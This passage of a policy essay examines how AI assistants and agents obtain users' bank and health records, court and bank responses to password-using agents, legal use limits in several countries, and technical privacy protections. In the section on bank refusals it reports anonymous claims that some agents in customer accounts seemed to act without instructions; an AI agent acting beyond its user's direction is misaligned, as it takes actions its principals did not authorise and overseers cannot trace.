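Health also collects information about other people. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* tells users to connect only their own records and to use a separate account or project for anyone else's. But the July version also invites users to add their family's health history, which describes parents and siblings who may not know it has been shared.

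All of these protections are promises by a company. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) quotes a privacy lawyer saying that America's medical privacy law covers data held by certain parties, such as healthcare providers and insurers. The promises do show that OpenAI can exclude connected records from training when it chooses to. But when it launched Finances, four months after its first promise about Health, it left conversations about bank records under the general setting.

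### Agents that log in as the user

Meta's Muse connects to users' bank accounts much as ChatGPT does. Its users can share balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information through Plaid (McGuirk, 2026, *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*). Perplexity, an AI search company, also uses Plaid to connect users' checking, savings and loan accounts, as Plaid (2026) announced in April. Each connection is separate, so someone who disconnected their bank from ChatGPT could still be sharing its data with Muse.

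Muse can also use websites that offer no connector. It opens a browser on its virtual machine in Meta's data centre and signs in with the user's password. According to Meta, as reported by PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, the machine stores the password and the agent uses it without seeing it. Meta says it doesn't share conversations or the machine's data with its advertising systems, and users can opt out of having their interactions used for training.

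OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can also browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. An agent that signs in with a password can open any page that the customer can, which was also the main weakness of screen scraping. If the renter asked such an agent about the apartment, it could read loan offers, letters about a missed payment and her messages to the bank's staff.

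Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, but not before ordinary browsing. Its designers thought that people who saw a prompt at every step would learn to approve everything. Asking only before sensitive actions is a sensible way to prevent serious mistakes, but it leaves most reading unsupervised. Users can limit some of Muse's access in advance, for instance by letting it read their email but not send any.

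Her one question would give a developer very different amounts of data by each route.

| Route | Read | Keep | Infer | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing three totals | Pay, rent, other spending | The chat, until she deletes it | That she may move | The chat, unless she opts out |
| Financial memories | Notes from earlier chats | The notes, until she deletes them | That she lives with a partner | Chats that use the notes, unless she opts out |
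| Finances in ChatGPT | Bank records and, if connected, her credit report | Synced data, for up to 30 days after she disconnects; chats and memories for longer | A new job, therapy, a late-paying partner | Chats that use the records, unless she opts out |
| Agent with her password | Any page her bank shows her | Whatever the agent saves, and the stored password | The same, plus anything in letters and messages | Her interactions, unless she opts out (Muse) |

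### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The dispute over agents that log in to users' accounts has reached the courts in a case about shopping. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon while the user is signed in. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Perplexity can therefore receive whatever the page shows, such as past orders or a home address.

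Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, and Comet's assistant didn't. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted an injunction ordering Perplexity to stop while the case continued. According to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the judge thought Amazon would probably win because a customer's permission didn't override the company's refusal. She also ordered Perplexity to delete the customer data that its agent had collected from password-protected pages.

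Under that reasoning, a data holder could have used hacking law to keep out any agent, whatever its customers wanted. But the order had little practical effect, because the appeals court suspended it and then cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as her tool. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's directly. He noted that under Amazon's interpretation, customers could face criminal liability for helping Perplexity to break in. Amazon challenged the decision, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

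The decision is a narrow one about who "accesses" a website under two hacking laws, and Smith wrote that different facts might lead to a different answer. Muse might be such a case, because its browser runs in Meta's data centre. Meta's machines therefore contact Amazon's directly, and a court might find it harder to treat the customer as the only one gaining access. The decision also removed the order to delete customers' data, but did not settle what Perplexity may do with the screenshots.

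The judges left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon did so. On 20 September, Muse users began to see a pop-up message that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions. The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to capture customers' login details. Meta says the agent can't see passwords, but that only partly answers the second complaint, because Meta's machine still stores them.

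MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Meta had refused Amazon's requests to remove Meta's shopping agent from Amazon's store. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it had a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep competitors out.

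### The banks' refusal

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, took a similar position on 13 October. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in, because the risk to customers and the bank was too great. But *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Joshua Hong, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, JPMorgan supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers. So the bank blocks agents that use customers' passwords, but customers can still share their data through a company such as Plaid.

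Madison Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking outside agents and that Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Her sources describe agents operating inside customers' accounts, usually with the customer's login and consent, and a few that seemed to act without instructions. Bank staff often can't tell whether the customer directed the activity. The sources are anonymous and gave no numbers, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. The reports are good evidence of what the banks fear but don't reliably show how often agents misbehave.

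The banks mainly worry that an agent will move money, so most have authorised, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets agents see a customer's finances without acting on them. This deals with the banks' concern, but developers can still read the data and draw inferences from it.

Still, steering agents towards connectors should reduce what developers read, for the same reasons that access tokens improved on screen scraping.

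### Has permission opened or closed routes?

User permission has mainly given developers more ways to obtain data. OpenAI launched Finances and Health to limited groups, then began offering Finances to a much wider public within about two months and Health within about six. Meta and Perplexity added bank connections in the same year. Where access was blocked, Amazon or the banks blocked it, often against the wishes of customers who had given an agent permission.

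Companies are also building ways for assistants to access data with the user's permission. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse their investments and place trades, which the customer must approve. Hong also reports that Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a standard, nicknamed Poppy, that would let an agent identify itself to a business and show that it has the customer's permission. If it works, it would address Amazon's complaint about unidentified agents and make it harder for data holders to justify refusing agents access.

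Users sometimes refuse to give assistants access to their data. According to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026), only 35% of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment details. But that reluctance is about spending, and someone who would never give an agent her card might still let it read her statements.

It is harder to say whether connectors have increased what developers learn, because that depends on what users would have done without them. Someone who would otherwise have given an agent her bank password discloses less by connecting through Plaid, but someone who would have typed three totals into a chat discloses far more. The second kind of user is probably much more common on ChatGPT, since 200 million people a month were asking it about money before they could connect a bank.

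## Do the rules limit what a recipient may do with the data?

Once a connector has delivered the renter's records to an assistant developer, the bank's software can't control them, so any further limit has to come from law, contracts or promises. Several legal systems allow a recipient to use the data only for the service the customer asked for. But most of these limits no longer apply if she agrees to further uses, and regulators have rarely enforced them against a recipient.

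Contracts among the bank, the aggregator and the app can forbid the app to sell the records or train on them. The renter usually isn't a party to these contracts, so she depends on the bank or the aggregator to enforce them. A company's promises to its own users are somewhat stronger in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can pursue a company that breaks them. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models built from users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled people about the feature. The order shows that a regulator can require a company to delete a trained model as well as the data behind it. But the case was about deception, and it would have been much weaker if Everalbum had told users plainly what it was doing.

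### The American use limit

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives Americans a right to their own financial records. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to put that right into practice. The rule requires banks to release records to a customer or to a firm she authorises.

The CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* also requires the firm to certify to the customer that it will collect, use and keep only what is "reasonably necessary" to provide the product or service she requested. Under the CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*, targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data never count as part of another service. A budgeting app therefore can't justify selling her records by arguing that the sales fund its budgeting service.

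An authorisation lasts at most a year. If the customer doesn't renew it, or revokes it sooner, the firm must stop collecting her data. It must also stop using and keeping the data it already has, unless it still reasonably needs it for the service she requested. When she revokes an authorisation, the firm must tell the bank, the aggregator and any other company it gave the records to. This is stricter than the British standard, which treats erasure as a separate matter. But if the renter disconnected one bank and kept using the assistant's budgeting tool, the developer could invoke the exception by arguing that it needed her old payments to show a trend.

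Under the CFPB's rule, a firm may still use the records for advertising, cross-selling or data sales if it offers that as a standalone product and the customer authorises it separately.

Training an AI model is not among the three named purposes. When the CFPB proposed the rule in 2023, its director said that firms could not use the data to train AI that manipulates consumers, according to Vixio's *US Unveils Long-Awaited Open Banking Proposal*. That statement doesn't cover most training, so the renter's case would depend on the general test. A developer doesn't need to train on her payments to tell her whether she can afford the apartment. But the rule's examples of permitted uses include improving the product or service that the customer requested. If the product is a budgeting tool, improving it might mean correcting the way it sorts payments. If the product is ChatGPT as a whole, almost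 any training could count as improving it. The narrower reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the CFPB wanted to prevent uses that consumers "would not expect and would reject". No court or regulator has decided which reading is correct.

### A rule that nobody has to follow

No company has yet had to comply with the rule. A bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB finalised it, and in May 2025, after a change of government, the CFPB itself asked the court to throw the rule out. In August the CFPB formally began to reconsider it. Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking* (2025) reports that on 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it finishes writing a new one. The order suspended the limits on recipients along with the duties that the banks objected to, as well as the banks' deadlines,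 the first of which would have fallen in 2026. According to National Law Review's *Federal Court Halts Implementation of CFPB’s Open Banking Rule* (2025), the court thought the rule probably exceeded the CFPB's authority and was arbitrary.

Work on the replacement has been slow. The CFPB at first seemed likely to issue an interim rule without asking for public comment, but it returned to the longer procedure after receiving more money from the Federal Reserve, according to Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*. On 6 August 2026 it sent a proposal, whose contents it did not make public, to the White House office that reviews major regulations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit,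 which sells data software to lenders, reported that the office was still reviewing the proposal in October. The usual 90 days for such a review ended in early November. After the review, the public will typically have 60 days to comment, so a final rule is unlikely before 2027. Meanwhile, the appeals court has put the case on hold.

The 2024 rule has not been repealed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might argue that they can enforce the rule themselves. They would probably have trouble using it against an assistant developer, because a recipient becomes bound by the use limits when it certifies that it will follow them, as it must to get records under the rule. As long as banks have no enforceable duty to answer requests under the rule, firms get records through private agreements,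 which need not include the same limits.

The new version could weaken or strengthen the use limits. Consumer Finance Monitor lists lighter restrictions on secondary use among the possible changes. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights* page lists four issues under reconsideration: security, privacy, who may act as a customer's representative, and who pays for access. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*, the CFPB raised the concern that people agree to the resale or licensing of their data without realising it. If the CFPB takes that concern seriously, it has reason to keep the separate authorisation for data sales.

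Two bills would also limit recipients. A New York bill, still in committee in October, would restrict them to what is reasonably necessary for the product the customer requested, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The GUARD Financial Data Act, in Congress, would limit companies to data that is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary "for each stated purpose". The company would state those purposes itself, so one that listed model training could presumably train on the data, whereas the New York bill would tie the limit to the customer's request. The federal bill would also override state privacy laws for the financial institutions it covers.

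### Europe's payment and privacy laws

European law has limited the use of bank data since 2018. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which Britain also adopted into its own law, forbids a licensed account information provider to use, access or store data for any purpose other than the account service the customer explicitly requested. The directive has no exception for improving products, so a developer that held such a licence would find it hard to defend training on the renter's payments without asking her.

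The GDPR also requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them, a principle called purpose limitation. Companies normally judge compatibility themselves, considering how closely the original and new purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and what the consequences might be. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, removed most of that freedom for bank data in guidelines from December 2020. A provider now needs the customer's consent or a specific law that allows it to use the records for something else.

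The guidelines are stricter about "silent parties", such as the renter's partner. The provider may not reuse his details for another purpose unless a law allows it, and it can't ask for his consent, because asking would mean first processing his data without a legal basis. Even if the renter agreed to training, a licensed developer would have to remove her partner's details from her records first. Guidelines don't bind the courts, but national regulators generally follow them.

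The licence is a weak point. If a licensed aggregator passed the records to an unlicensed developer, the developer would be bound by the GDPR and its contract with the aggregator, and the GDPR alone is more permissive about training than the licensing rules. In December 2024 the EDPB accepted that developers can sometimes rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires no consent but must be weighed against people's rights. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. That November the European Commission proposed writing legitimate interest into the GDPR as a basis for AI development, along with a right to object. A European who types her salary into a chat may therefore have less protection from training than one whose salary data comes through a licensed provider.

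Regulators have imposed large GDPR fines over advertising, security and transfers of data abroad. None of the best-known cases involves an open banking app reusing bank records, so it is unclear how firmly regulators would apply the guidelines to an assistant.

### Neutral intermediaries and excluded platforms

The EU has also tried to limit data use by regulating who may act as an intermediary and who may receive the data. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers services that connect people or companies who hold data with those who want to use it. The provider of such a service may not use the data for its own purposes and must run the service through a separate legal entity. A developer that hosted personal data stores under this law could not train on their contents.

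The duty applies only to the intermediary. An app that reads the renter's pod through a neutral host is a data user, and the Data Governance Act doesn't prevent it from training on what it reads. Supervision of intermediaries was also slow to start, and in 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 18 member states that had not properly set up the supervisory bodies.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen these rules by making registration voluntary and by accepting functional separation, such as distinct teams and systems, instead of requiring a separate company. Few firms had registered, and the Commission hoped lighter duties would attract more. The change would matter most for a developer that wanted to run both the data store and the assistant. The developer could keep both in one company, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether data had passed between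 them. It could also decline to register and offer a similar service without the duty of neutrality.

The regulation on financial data access that the Commission proposed in 2023 would extend open banking to savings, investments, pensions and many kinds of insurance. Recipients could use the data only for purposes the customer had agreed to. The most contested question has been whether to admit "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that have special duties under the Digital Markets Act, such as Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Supporters of a ban, notably Germany, fear that these companies would combine financial records with everything else they know about a person. The technology industry replies that a ban would reduce customers' choices and protect banks from competition. The negotiators had not agreed on a law by the end of 2025.

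A ban on gatekeepers would be easier to enforce than a limit on use, because a data holder can check a recipient's name before it sends anything. But it would be a poor substitute. It would keep the renter's pension records from Google and Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not gatekeepers when the negotiators discussed the ban, could still use the records in the same way.

### India and Australia

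In India, financial records pass through account aggregators that can't read them, and only firms under a financial regulator may receive them. The Reserve Bank of India also forbids aggregators to store the records or run any other business. Each consent is a digital record that states the purpose, how often the recipient may fetch the data and how long it may keep it. In the British standard, by contrast, the bank never learns the purpose. The standard Indian purposes include wealth management and budgeting, but not model training. A general assistant developer could not join the network without a licence. A licensed bank or investment app could still receive the records and build an assistant that uses them, and the aggregator could not tell whether that firm kept to the stated purpose.

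India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 limits a person's consent to the data necessary for the specified purpose. The law gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for a user's contact list. Even if she agrees, her consent doesn't cover the contacts, because the app doesn't need them to provide medical advice. The law also creates consent managers, registered firms through which people can give and withdraw permission across many companies. The government's rules require that these firms be unable to read the data they help to share. Most companies' duties begin in May 2027 under the timetable published in November 2025, so there is no enforcement record yet.

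Australia has the most detailed rules for recipients. Under the Consumer Data Right, an accredited firm may collect and use only the data it reasonably needs for the service the customer requested, and it must delete or de-identify data it no longer needs. It may separately ask the customer for permission to use the data for general research, which might cover training AI models.

With the customer's consent, an accredited firm may also send an "insight" to a company that isn't accredited. An insight about several payments may not reveal the amount or date of any one of them. So an Australian renter could have an accredited firm confirm her monthly income to an assistant, which is close to releasing one of her three totals. The Consumer Data Right no longer protects the figure after that, although the assistant's developer would have received very little.

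Australian enforcement has concentrated on the banks. In 2025 National Australia Bank paid penalties of A$751,200 after the competition regulator alleged that it had supplied faulty data about credit limits. Every recipient of a bank's faulty data has evidence of the error, but when a recipient misuses correct data, the evidence is only on its own systems.

| Rules | May the recipient train on her bank records without asking? | And if she agrees separately? | Enforcement against recipients |
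|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1033 rule | Probably not, unless training counts as improving the service | Probably | None, since a court has blocked the rule |
| EU payment rules | No, if it holds a licence | Yes, after removing her partner's data | No well-known case |
| India, account aggregators | No, and most AI developers can't receive them | Not under the standard purposes | No well-known case |
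| Australia, Consumer Data Right | No | Possibly, as research | Penalties have mainly fallen on banks |

### Can consent permit anything?

In most of these systems, a developer could get permission to train on the renter's records by showing her one more consent screen. If she presses "allow" as readily as critics of consent expect, the limits are mostly procedural, and the developer gets her data and a legal defence for using it.

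During the CFPB's rulemaking under Section 1033, a trade association of nonbank firms complained that the use limits overrode consumers' choices about their own data. The CFPB answered with an argument from the law of agency. Section 1033 gives consumers the right of access, and the law defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting on a person's behalf. An agent must put that person's interests first, and the person can release the agent from this duty only if they understand what they are agreeing to. The CFPB therefore allowed separate authorisations but barred firms from including advertising or data sales in the permission for something else. On this view, informed and specific consent can permit almost any use.

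There is some evidence that people choose differently when asked about data use separately. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most estimates found that well under half of users agreed, and Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Those users had already accepted the apps' terms, which had allowed much of the tracking. However, Apple wrote the main part of the request and made the button for refusing as prominent as the one for agreeing. An assistant developer that designs its own prompt would have a strong incentive to make agreeing easier.

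Developers can also charge people who refuse consent. Meta offered Europeans a choice between advertising based on their combined data and a paid subscription. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million because neither option gave people an equivalent service that used less of their data. An assistant developer could similarly make its bank connection free only for people who allow training on their data. People with the least money would be the most likely to consent, even though their consent might be informed.

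Lawmakers can ban a use of data even if the user consents to it, and some already have. Maryland forbids companies to sell sensitive data, such as health data, even if the person agrees. The EU's Data Act, which gives people access to data from their connected devices, prevents gatekeepers from receiving that data as third parties even at the user's request. Australian recipients generally may not even ask a customer for permission to build a profile of someone else who appears in her records. The Australian ban addresses a problem that consent can't solve, since a customer has no right to give away someone else's privacy.

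Bans stop even people who understand the terms and want to accept them, such as someone happy to contribute her records to a better budgeting model. A broad ban might also prevent useful work, such as training a system to detect fraud. Lawmakers would have to define "training" carefully, because a developer might learn from users' corrections or from summaries of their records without training on the records themselves. Enforcement would depend on the regulator's ability to discover breaches, which would usually require access to the developer's training logs or an employee willing to talk.

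A narrow ban on training with connected bank records would avoid most of these drawbacks. OpenAI already excludes connected medical records from training, so such a ban is evidently practical. It would spare the renter a choice she is badly placed to make and protect her partner, whose consent nobody sought. It would not cover the salary she types into the chat. The developer could also still use her bank records to answer her, keep them while she stayed connected and draw conclusions from them.

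## Which technical measures could stop a developer keeping or inferring more?

Technical measures could restrict the uses of data that a ban on training still allows, but only by changing what the developer receives in readable form. Once the renter's payment records reach a model on a company's servers, she has disclosed them, and the model can infer things about her that no record states.

### What models can infer

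In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated their chats and gave their age, gender and country. The researchers used an open model, Llama 3.3, to remove messages in which people described themselves outright, for instance as a 22-year-old student. They then asked the same model to guess each person's details from the remaining messages.

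The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. F1 combines how often a guess is right with how many of the true cases the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 respectively. When the model got someone's country or gender right, it had usually settled on the answer within the first 5% of the history.

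Some of this is unsurprising, since most Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese. But the model mistook about half of the women for men, often because they asked technical questions, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. A developer that acted on such guesses would treat many people wrongly, and those people couldn't correct guesses they never saw. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so current models can probably infer more.

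Purchase records reveal some life events much better than others. Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, gave an open model the Amazon histories of 3,781 customers who had also answered a survey about their lives. Given one customer who had become pregnant and one who had not, the model rated the right one as more likely about 82% of the time. It was right 54% of the time for a move and 50% for a lost job, the latter no better than chance. The renter's bank records would reveal a lost job much more clearly than her shopping, because her pay would stop arriving.

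Cost would not stop an assistant developer from making this kind of inference. Mitsuhashi and his co-authors estimated that having a model read one person's history costs between a tenth of a cent and one cent. They also found a cheaper method, which labels common payment patterns once instead of reading each customer's history separately. A major Japanese bank now uses it to profile tens of millions of customers for marketing.

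### What a personal store can't control

Janssen, Singh and Jennifer Cobbe found in 2020 that users lose some control over their data once it leaves a personal data store, because the store governs who can read the data but not what they do with it. Apps often have to declare which data they use and for what purpose, but they rarely explain why they need that data rather than something less sensitive. The renter would need that explanation to decide whether to send a year of payments or three totals.

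The company that provides the store would also struggle to police the apps. Most providers deliberately make themselves unable to look inside users' stores, so they can't easily catch an app that breaks its terms. Monitoring the stores would create a way in that attackers could use, and the provider might earn money from the apps it had to penalize.

Janssen and her co-authors conclude that personal stores rest on the mistaken idea that people with enough information can overcome a disadvantage built into the whole market. A user might let an app build a detailed profile without realising that the company could later use it to influence her. The criticism applies most clearly to stores that send records out. Stores that run the app's code themselves and release only the result do better, but the result can itself be a profile. If the code returned "likely to accept a higher rent", the company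 would learn what it wanted to know even though the renter's payment records never left her store.

In *Inference from Private Data*, Berners-Lee (2023) looks forward to assistants that understand people's private lives, and expects that law and policy will have to provide protection that the data architecture can't. The source is a personal note and a first draft, but his view carries weight because he created Solid and has more reason than most to claim that it is enough.

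### Sending less

Puda, a prototype from the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank and several partners, shows how much quality an assistant loses when it receives less data (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, *Puda*, 2026). Its browser extension records the pages a person visits and produces three versions of that record. The most detailed version lists each page's address and title with a summary. A shorter version contains only keywords, which can still include place names or illnesses. The least detailed version contains only topics from a fixed list, so it can't include an unexpected name. The user chooses which version an outside assistant receives.

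To test it, eight people browsed the web as 20 invented characters. A travel assistant then planned trips for each character using different amounts of data, and a language model scored the plans out of 5.

| What the travel assistant received | Average score | Share of the gain from browsing data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 | Not applicable |
| Name, birth date, gender and address | 3.30 | 0% |
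| The same, plus broad topics (from 26) | 3.73 | 42% |
| The same, plus specific topics (from 810) | 4.20 | 88% |
| The same, plus keywords (best setting) | 4.27 | 95% |
| The same, plus detailed history | 4.32 | 100% |

Specific topics lost 12% of the benefit that detailed browsing history added, as the last column of the table shows. Maeda and colleagues stress that topics achieved 97.2% of the score for detailed history, but that figure understates the loss because a name, age and address alone achieved 76%. The loss is still small in exchange for withholding every page the person visited. Topics also cost the developer less, because the model has less to read.

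The test has several weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the plans and scored them, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human judges. Every version with browsing data included the person's name and address, so the assistant always knew whose tastes it was reading about. The team designed a permission system but didn't build it. They used GPT-5 nano, a cloud model from OpenAI, to pick the topics, so an AI company still received the detailed history. The job was too large for many models that run on a personal device. The design protects a user only if a model under her control can pick the topics.

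Maeda and colleagues also ranked the versions by expected privacy, but did not test what a model could infer from each. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran that kind of test on the Amazon data. The same model judged each customer twice, once from the full purchase history and once from short labels derived from it, such as one for parents who buy educational toys. Across ten traits, its judgements were equally accurate on average, though the labels did slightly worse on pregnancy. A summary written to describe a person can therefore reveal about as much as the records behind it. The renter's three totals protect her better because they leave out her therapist, her employer and her partner.

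*GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a program that infers traits such as age, income and occupation from a person's posts and cites the posts that support each inference. It succeeded 86.7% of the time on a set of invented profiles. Removing the cited posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random, so a tool on the user's side could perhaps find and withhold only the few revealing items.

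Sending less is harder in a conversation, where the assistant influences what the user says. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users with profiles drawn from American census data, each of whom had 80 conversations with an assistant. When the assistant used its memory of earlier conversations, its answers improved, but the accumulated record also revealed more about the user. The assistant mentioned something it remembered or assumed, and the user confirmed it or let it pass. After the opening message of a conversation, users explicitly stated a personal detail in 18.5% of their messages when the assistant used memory and 12.1% when it did not.

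Users couldn't prevent the models' inferences by declining to answer. Simulated users without health insurance refused to discuss insurance more often than insured ones, and after a refusal the models became more likely to guess that the user was uninsured. Lenders draw a similar conclusion when an applicant withholds bank records.

Kaneko and colleagues then tried filters that rejected revealing messages before the assistant saw them. The strictest filter made the record less revealing but also removed most of the benefit of memory. A short instruction telling the assistant not to state or assume personal details worked better. With it, the record revealed about as much as it did without memory, and the answers kept most of their improvement. But the developer writes the assistant's instructions, so a user-held store can't enforce this remedy. A pilot with eight real people supported the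 finding that memory makes the record more revealing, but the comparison of remedies used simulated users.

### Running the model on the user's device

If the model runs on the renter's phone, it can read every payment without sending any to the developer. This blocks all four uses, provided the app doesn't report back. It doesn't remove other copies of her records. If the phone fetches them through an aggregator such as Plaid, the aggregator still has them.

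The main drawback is lower quality, because a phone can run only a fairly small model. The Puda prototype used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to summarize pages and extract keywords, but relied on the cloud to analyze a whole history. The gap should shrink as small models improve, and Maeda and colleagues expect this too.

Larger open models can already do demanding work on an organisation's own machines. The Japanese bank runs a model with about 30 billion parameters on its premises, so its customers' transactions never leave the bank. But the bank uses the model to decide who gets advertising. Running a model close to the data therefore protects customers from outsiders, such as AI companies, but not from whoever operates the model.

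A split design gives the hard reasoning to a cloud model that never sees the raw records. In 2025 Stanford researchers tested one, called Minions, on questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. A small local model read each document and exchanged messages about it with a stronger cloud model. This reached 87% of the cloud model's performance when it read the full documents itself. When the researchers had the cloud model break each question into small jobs for the local one, the figure rose to 97.9%.

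The Stanford team wanted to cut the cost of cloud models, not protect privacy, and the local model could quote the document in its messages. A private version would need strict limits on what those messages may contain. A model that checks each message will sometimes make mistakes, as Maeda and colleagues argue about privacy assistants in general. A fixed format that allows only a number or a "yes" is more reliable, but it also restricts the help the cloud model can give.

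An assistant on the user's device can also give information away by acting on it. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, describe an assistant that remembers a medical restriction and books appointments to suit it. The booking service sees the chosen time and may learn something from it. The researchers add that deleting the original fact doesn't delete summaries or habits the assistant has already derived from it, so the user has to delete those too.

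Keeping everything on one device also has practical drawbacks. Losing the phone can mean losing the records, and a person's laptop and phone need the same data. Researchers who favour cloud storage add that personal data quickly outgrows a single device. That is a fair objection for an assistant that records meetings and conversations all day, but not for the renter's bank payments, since a year of them would take up less space than a photograph.

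### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing is designed to let a powerful cloud model process data without the server's operator being able to read it. The user's device first requests proof of which software the server is running. The server's chip returns a signed fingerprint of the software, which the device checks against a list of approved versions. If it matches, the device encrypts the request so that only a sealed part of the server can open it. The model answers there, and its reply is also encrypted.

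Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists its five guarantees. The system uses data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards, which engineers call stateless computation. Technical controls enforce this, so it does not depend on staff following a policy. Nobody, including Apple's engineers, has special access while the system runs. An attacker can't single out one user's requests, and outside researchers can check the software.

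In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centres to Google Cloud, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains. Stan's *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (2026) reports that the new Siri uses a customised version of Google's Gemini model and that Apple says it never stores the data. Users previously relied on Apple alone for the chips, software and buildings. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that the protection in Google's data centres depends on NVIDIA's graphics chips, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip.

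A system that keeps nothing from each request can't give an assistant a memory. The sealed area is too small and expensive to hold years of personal data for everyone, so the memories have to be stored on an ordinary disk outside it. Encryption hides their contents, but the disk's operator can still see which memories the system fetches. Because a search fetches memories similar to the question, this can reveal almost as much as the question itself.

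*Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that hides this pattern using a technique called oblivious RAM. Each search reads and rewrites a fixed number of encrypted blocks, regardless of which ones it needs, so all searches look alike from outside. A small index of people, dates and sources stays inside the sealed area and narrows the search, so the system can find, for example, what a particular person wrote last Monday.

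The protection adds little delay. A question took 2.27 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds for the same system without it. The team estimated that serving a million users would cost $3.68 million a year, including the models, or less than $4 per person. Loading each user's whole memory into the sealed area for every request would cost about nine times as much. The data in these tests was invented, and each user asked only three or four questions a day. In a replay of three years of data, this system and a comparable one with unprotected maintenance both answered about 52% of questions correctly, so the privacy protection didn't cause the low accuracy. A major AI company is considering the techniques for a service with millions of users.

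Users of sealed hardware still have to trust the chip makers, whose signatures authenticate the software, and whoever approves that software. The fingerprint proves only which version is running, not that it is harmless. If an approved version copied requests to a training log, the device's check would still succeed. Independent researchers would have to find the problem by reading the code, so it is important that the developer publishes it.

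The hardware can also fail. Kaviani and colleagues assume that nobody has broken into the sealed area, and their guarantee does not cover physical or timing attacks. Researchers have defeated this kind of protection by attaching a device between the processor and its memory. This requires physical access to the machine, which outside hackers rarely have but the data centre's operator always has. Opal also reveals which user is contacting the service and whether she is asking a question or storing something.

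Where these conditions hold, the developer's staff and other systems can't read the renter's payments, and the developer can't train on them. The model still infers things about her to answer, but the inferences stay inside the sealed area or in encrypted storage that the developer can't open. Losing data that could improve its models may be a bigger obstacle for the developer than the price of the servers.

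### Several models, one pod

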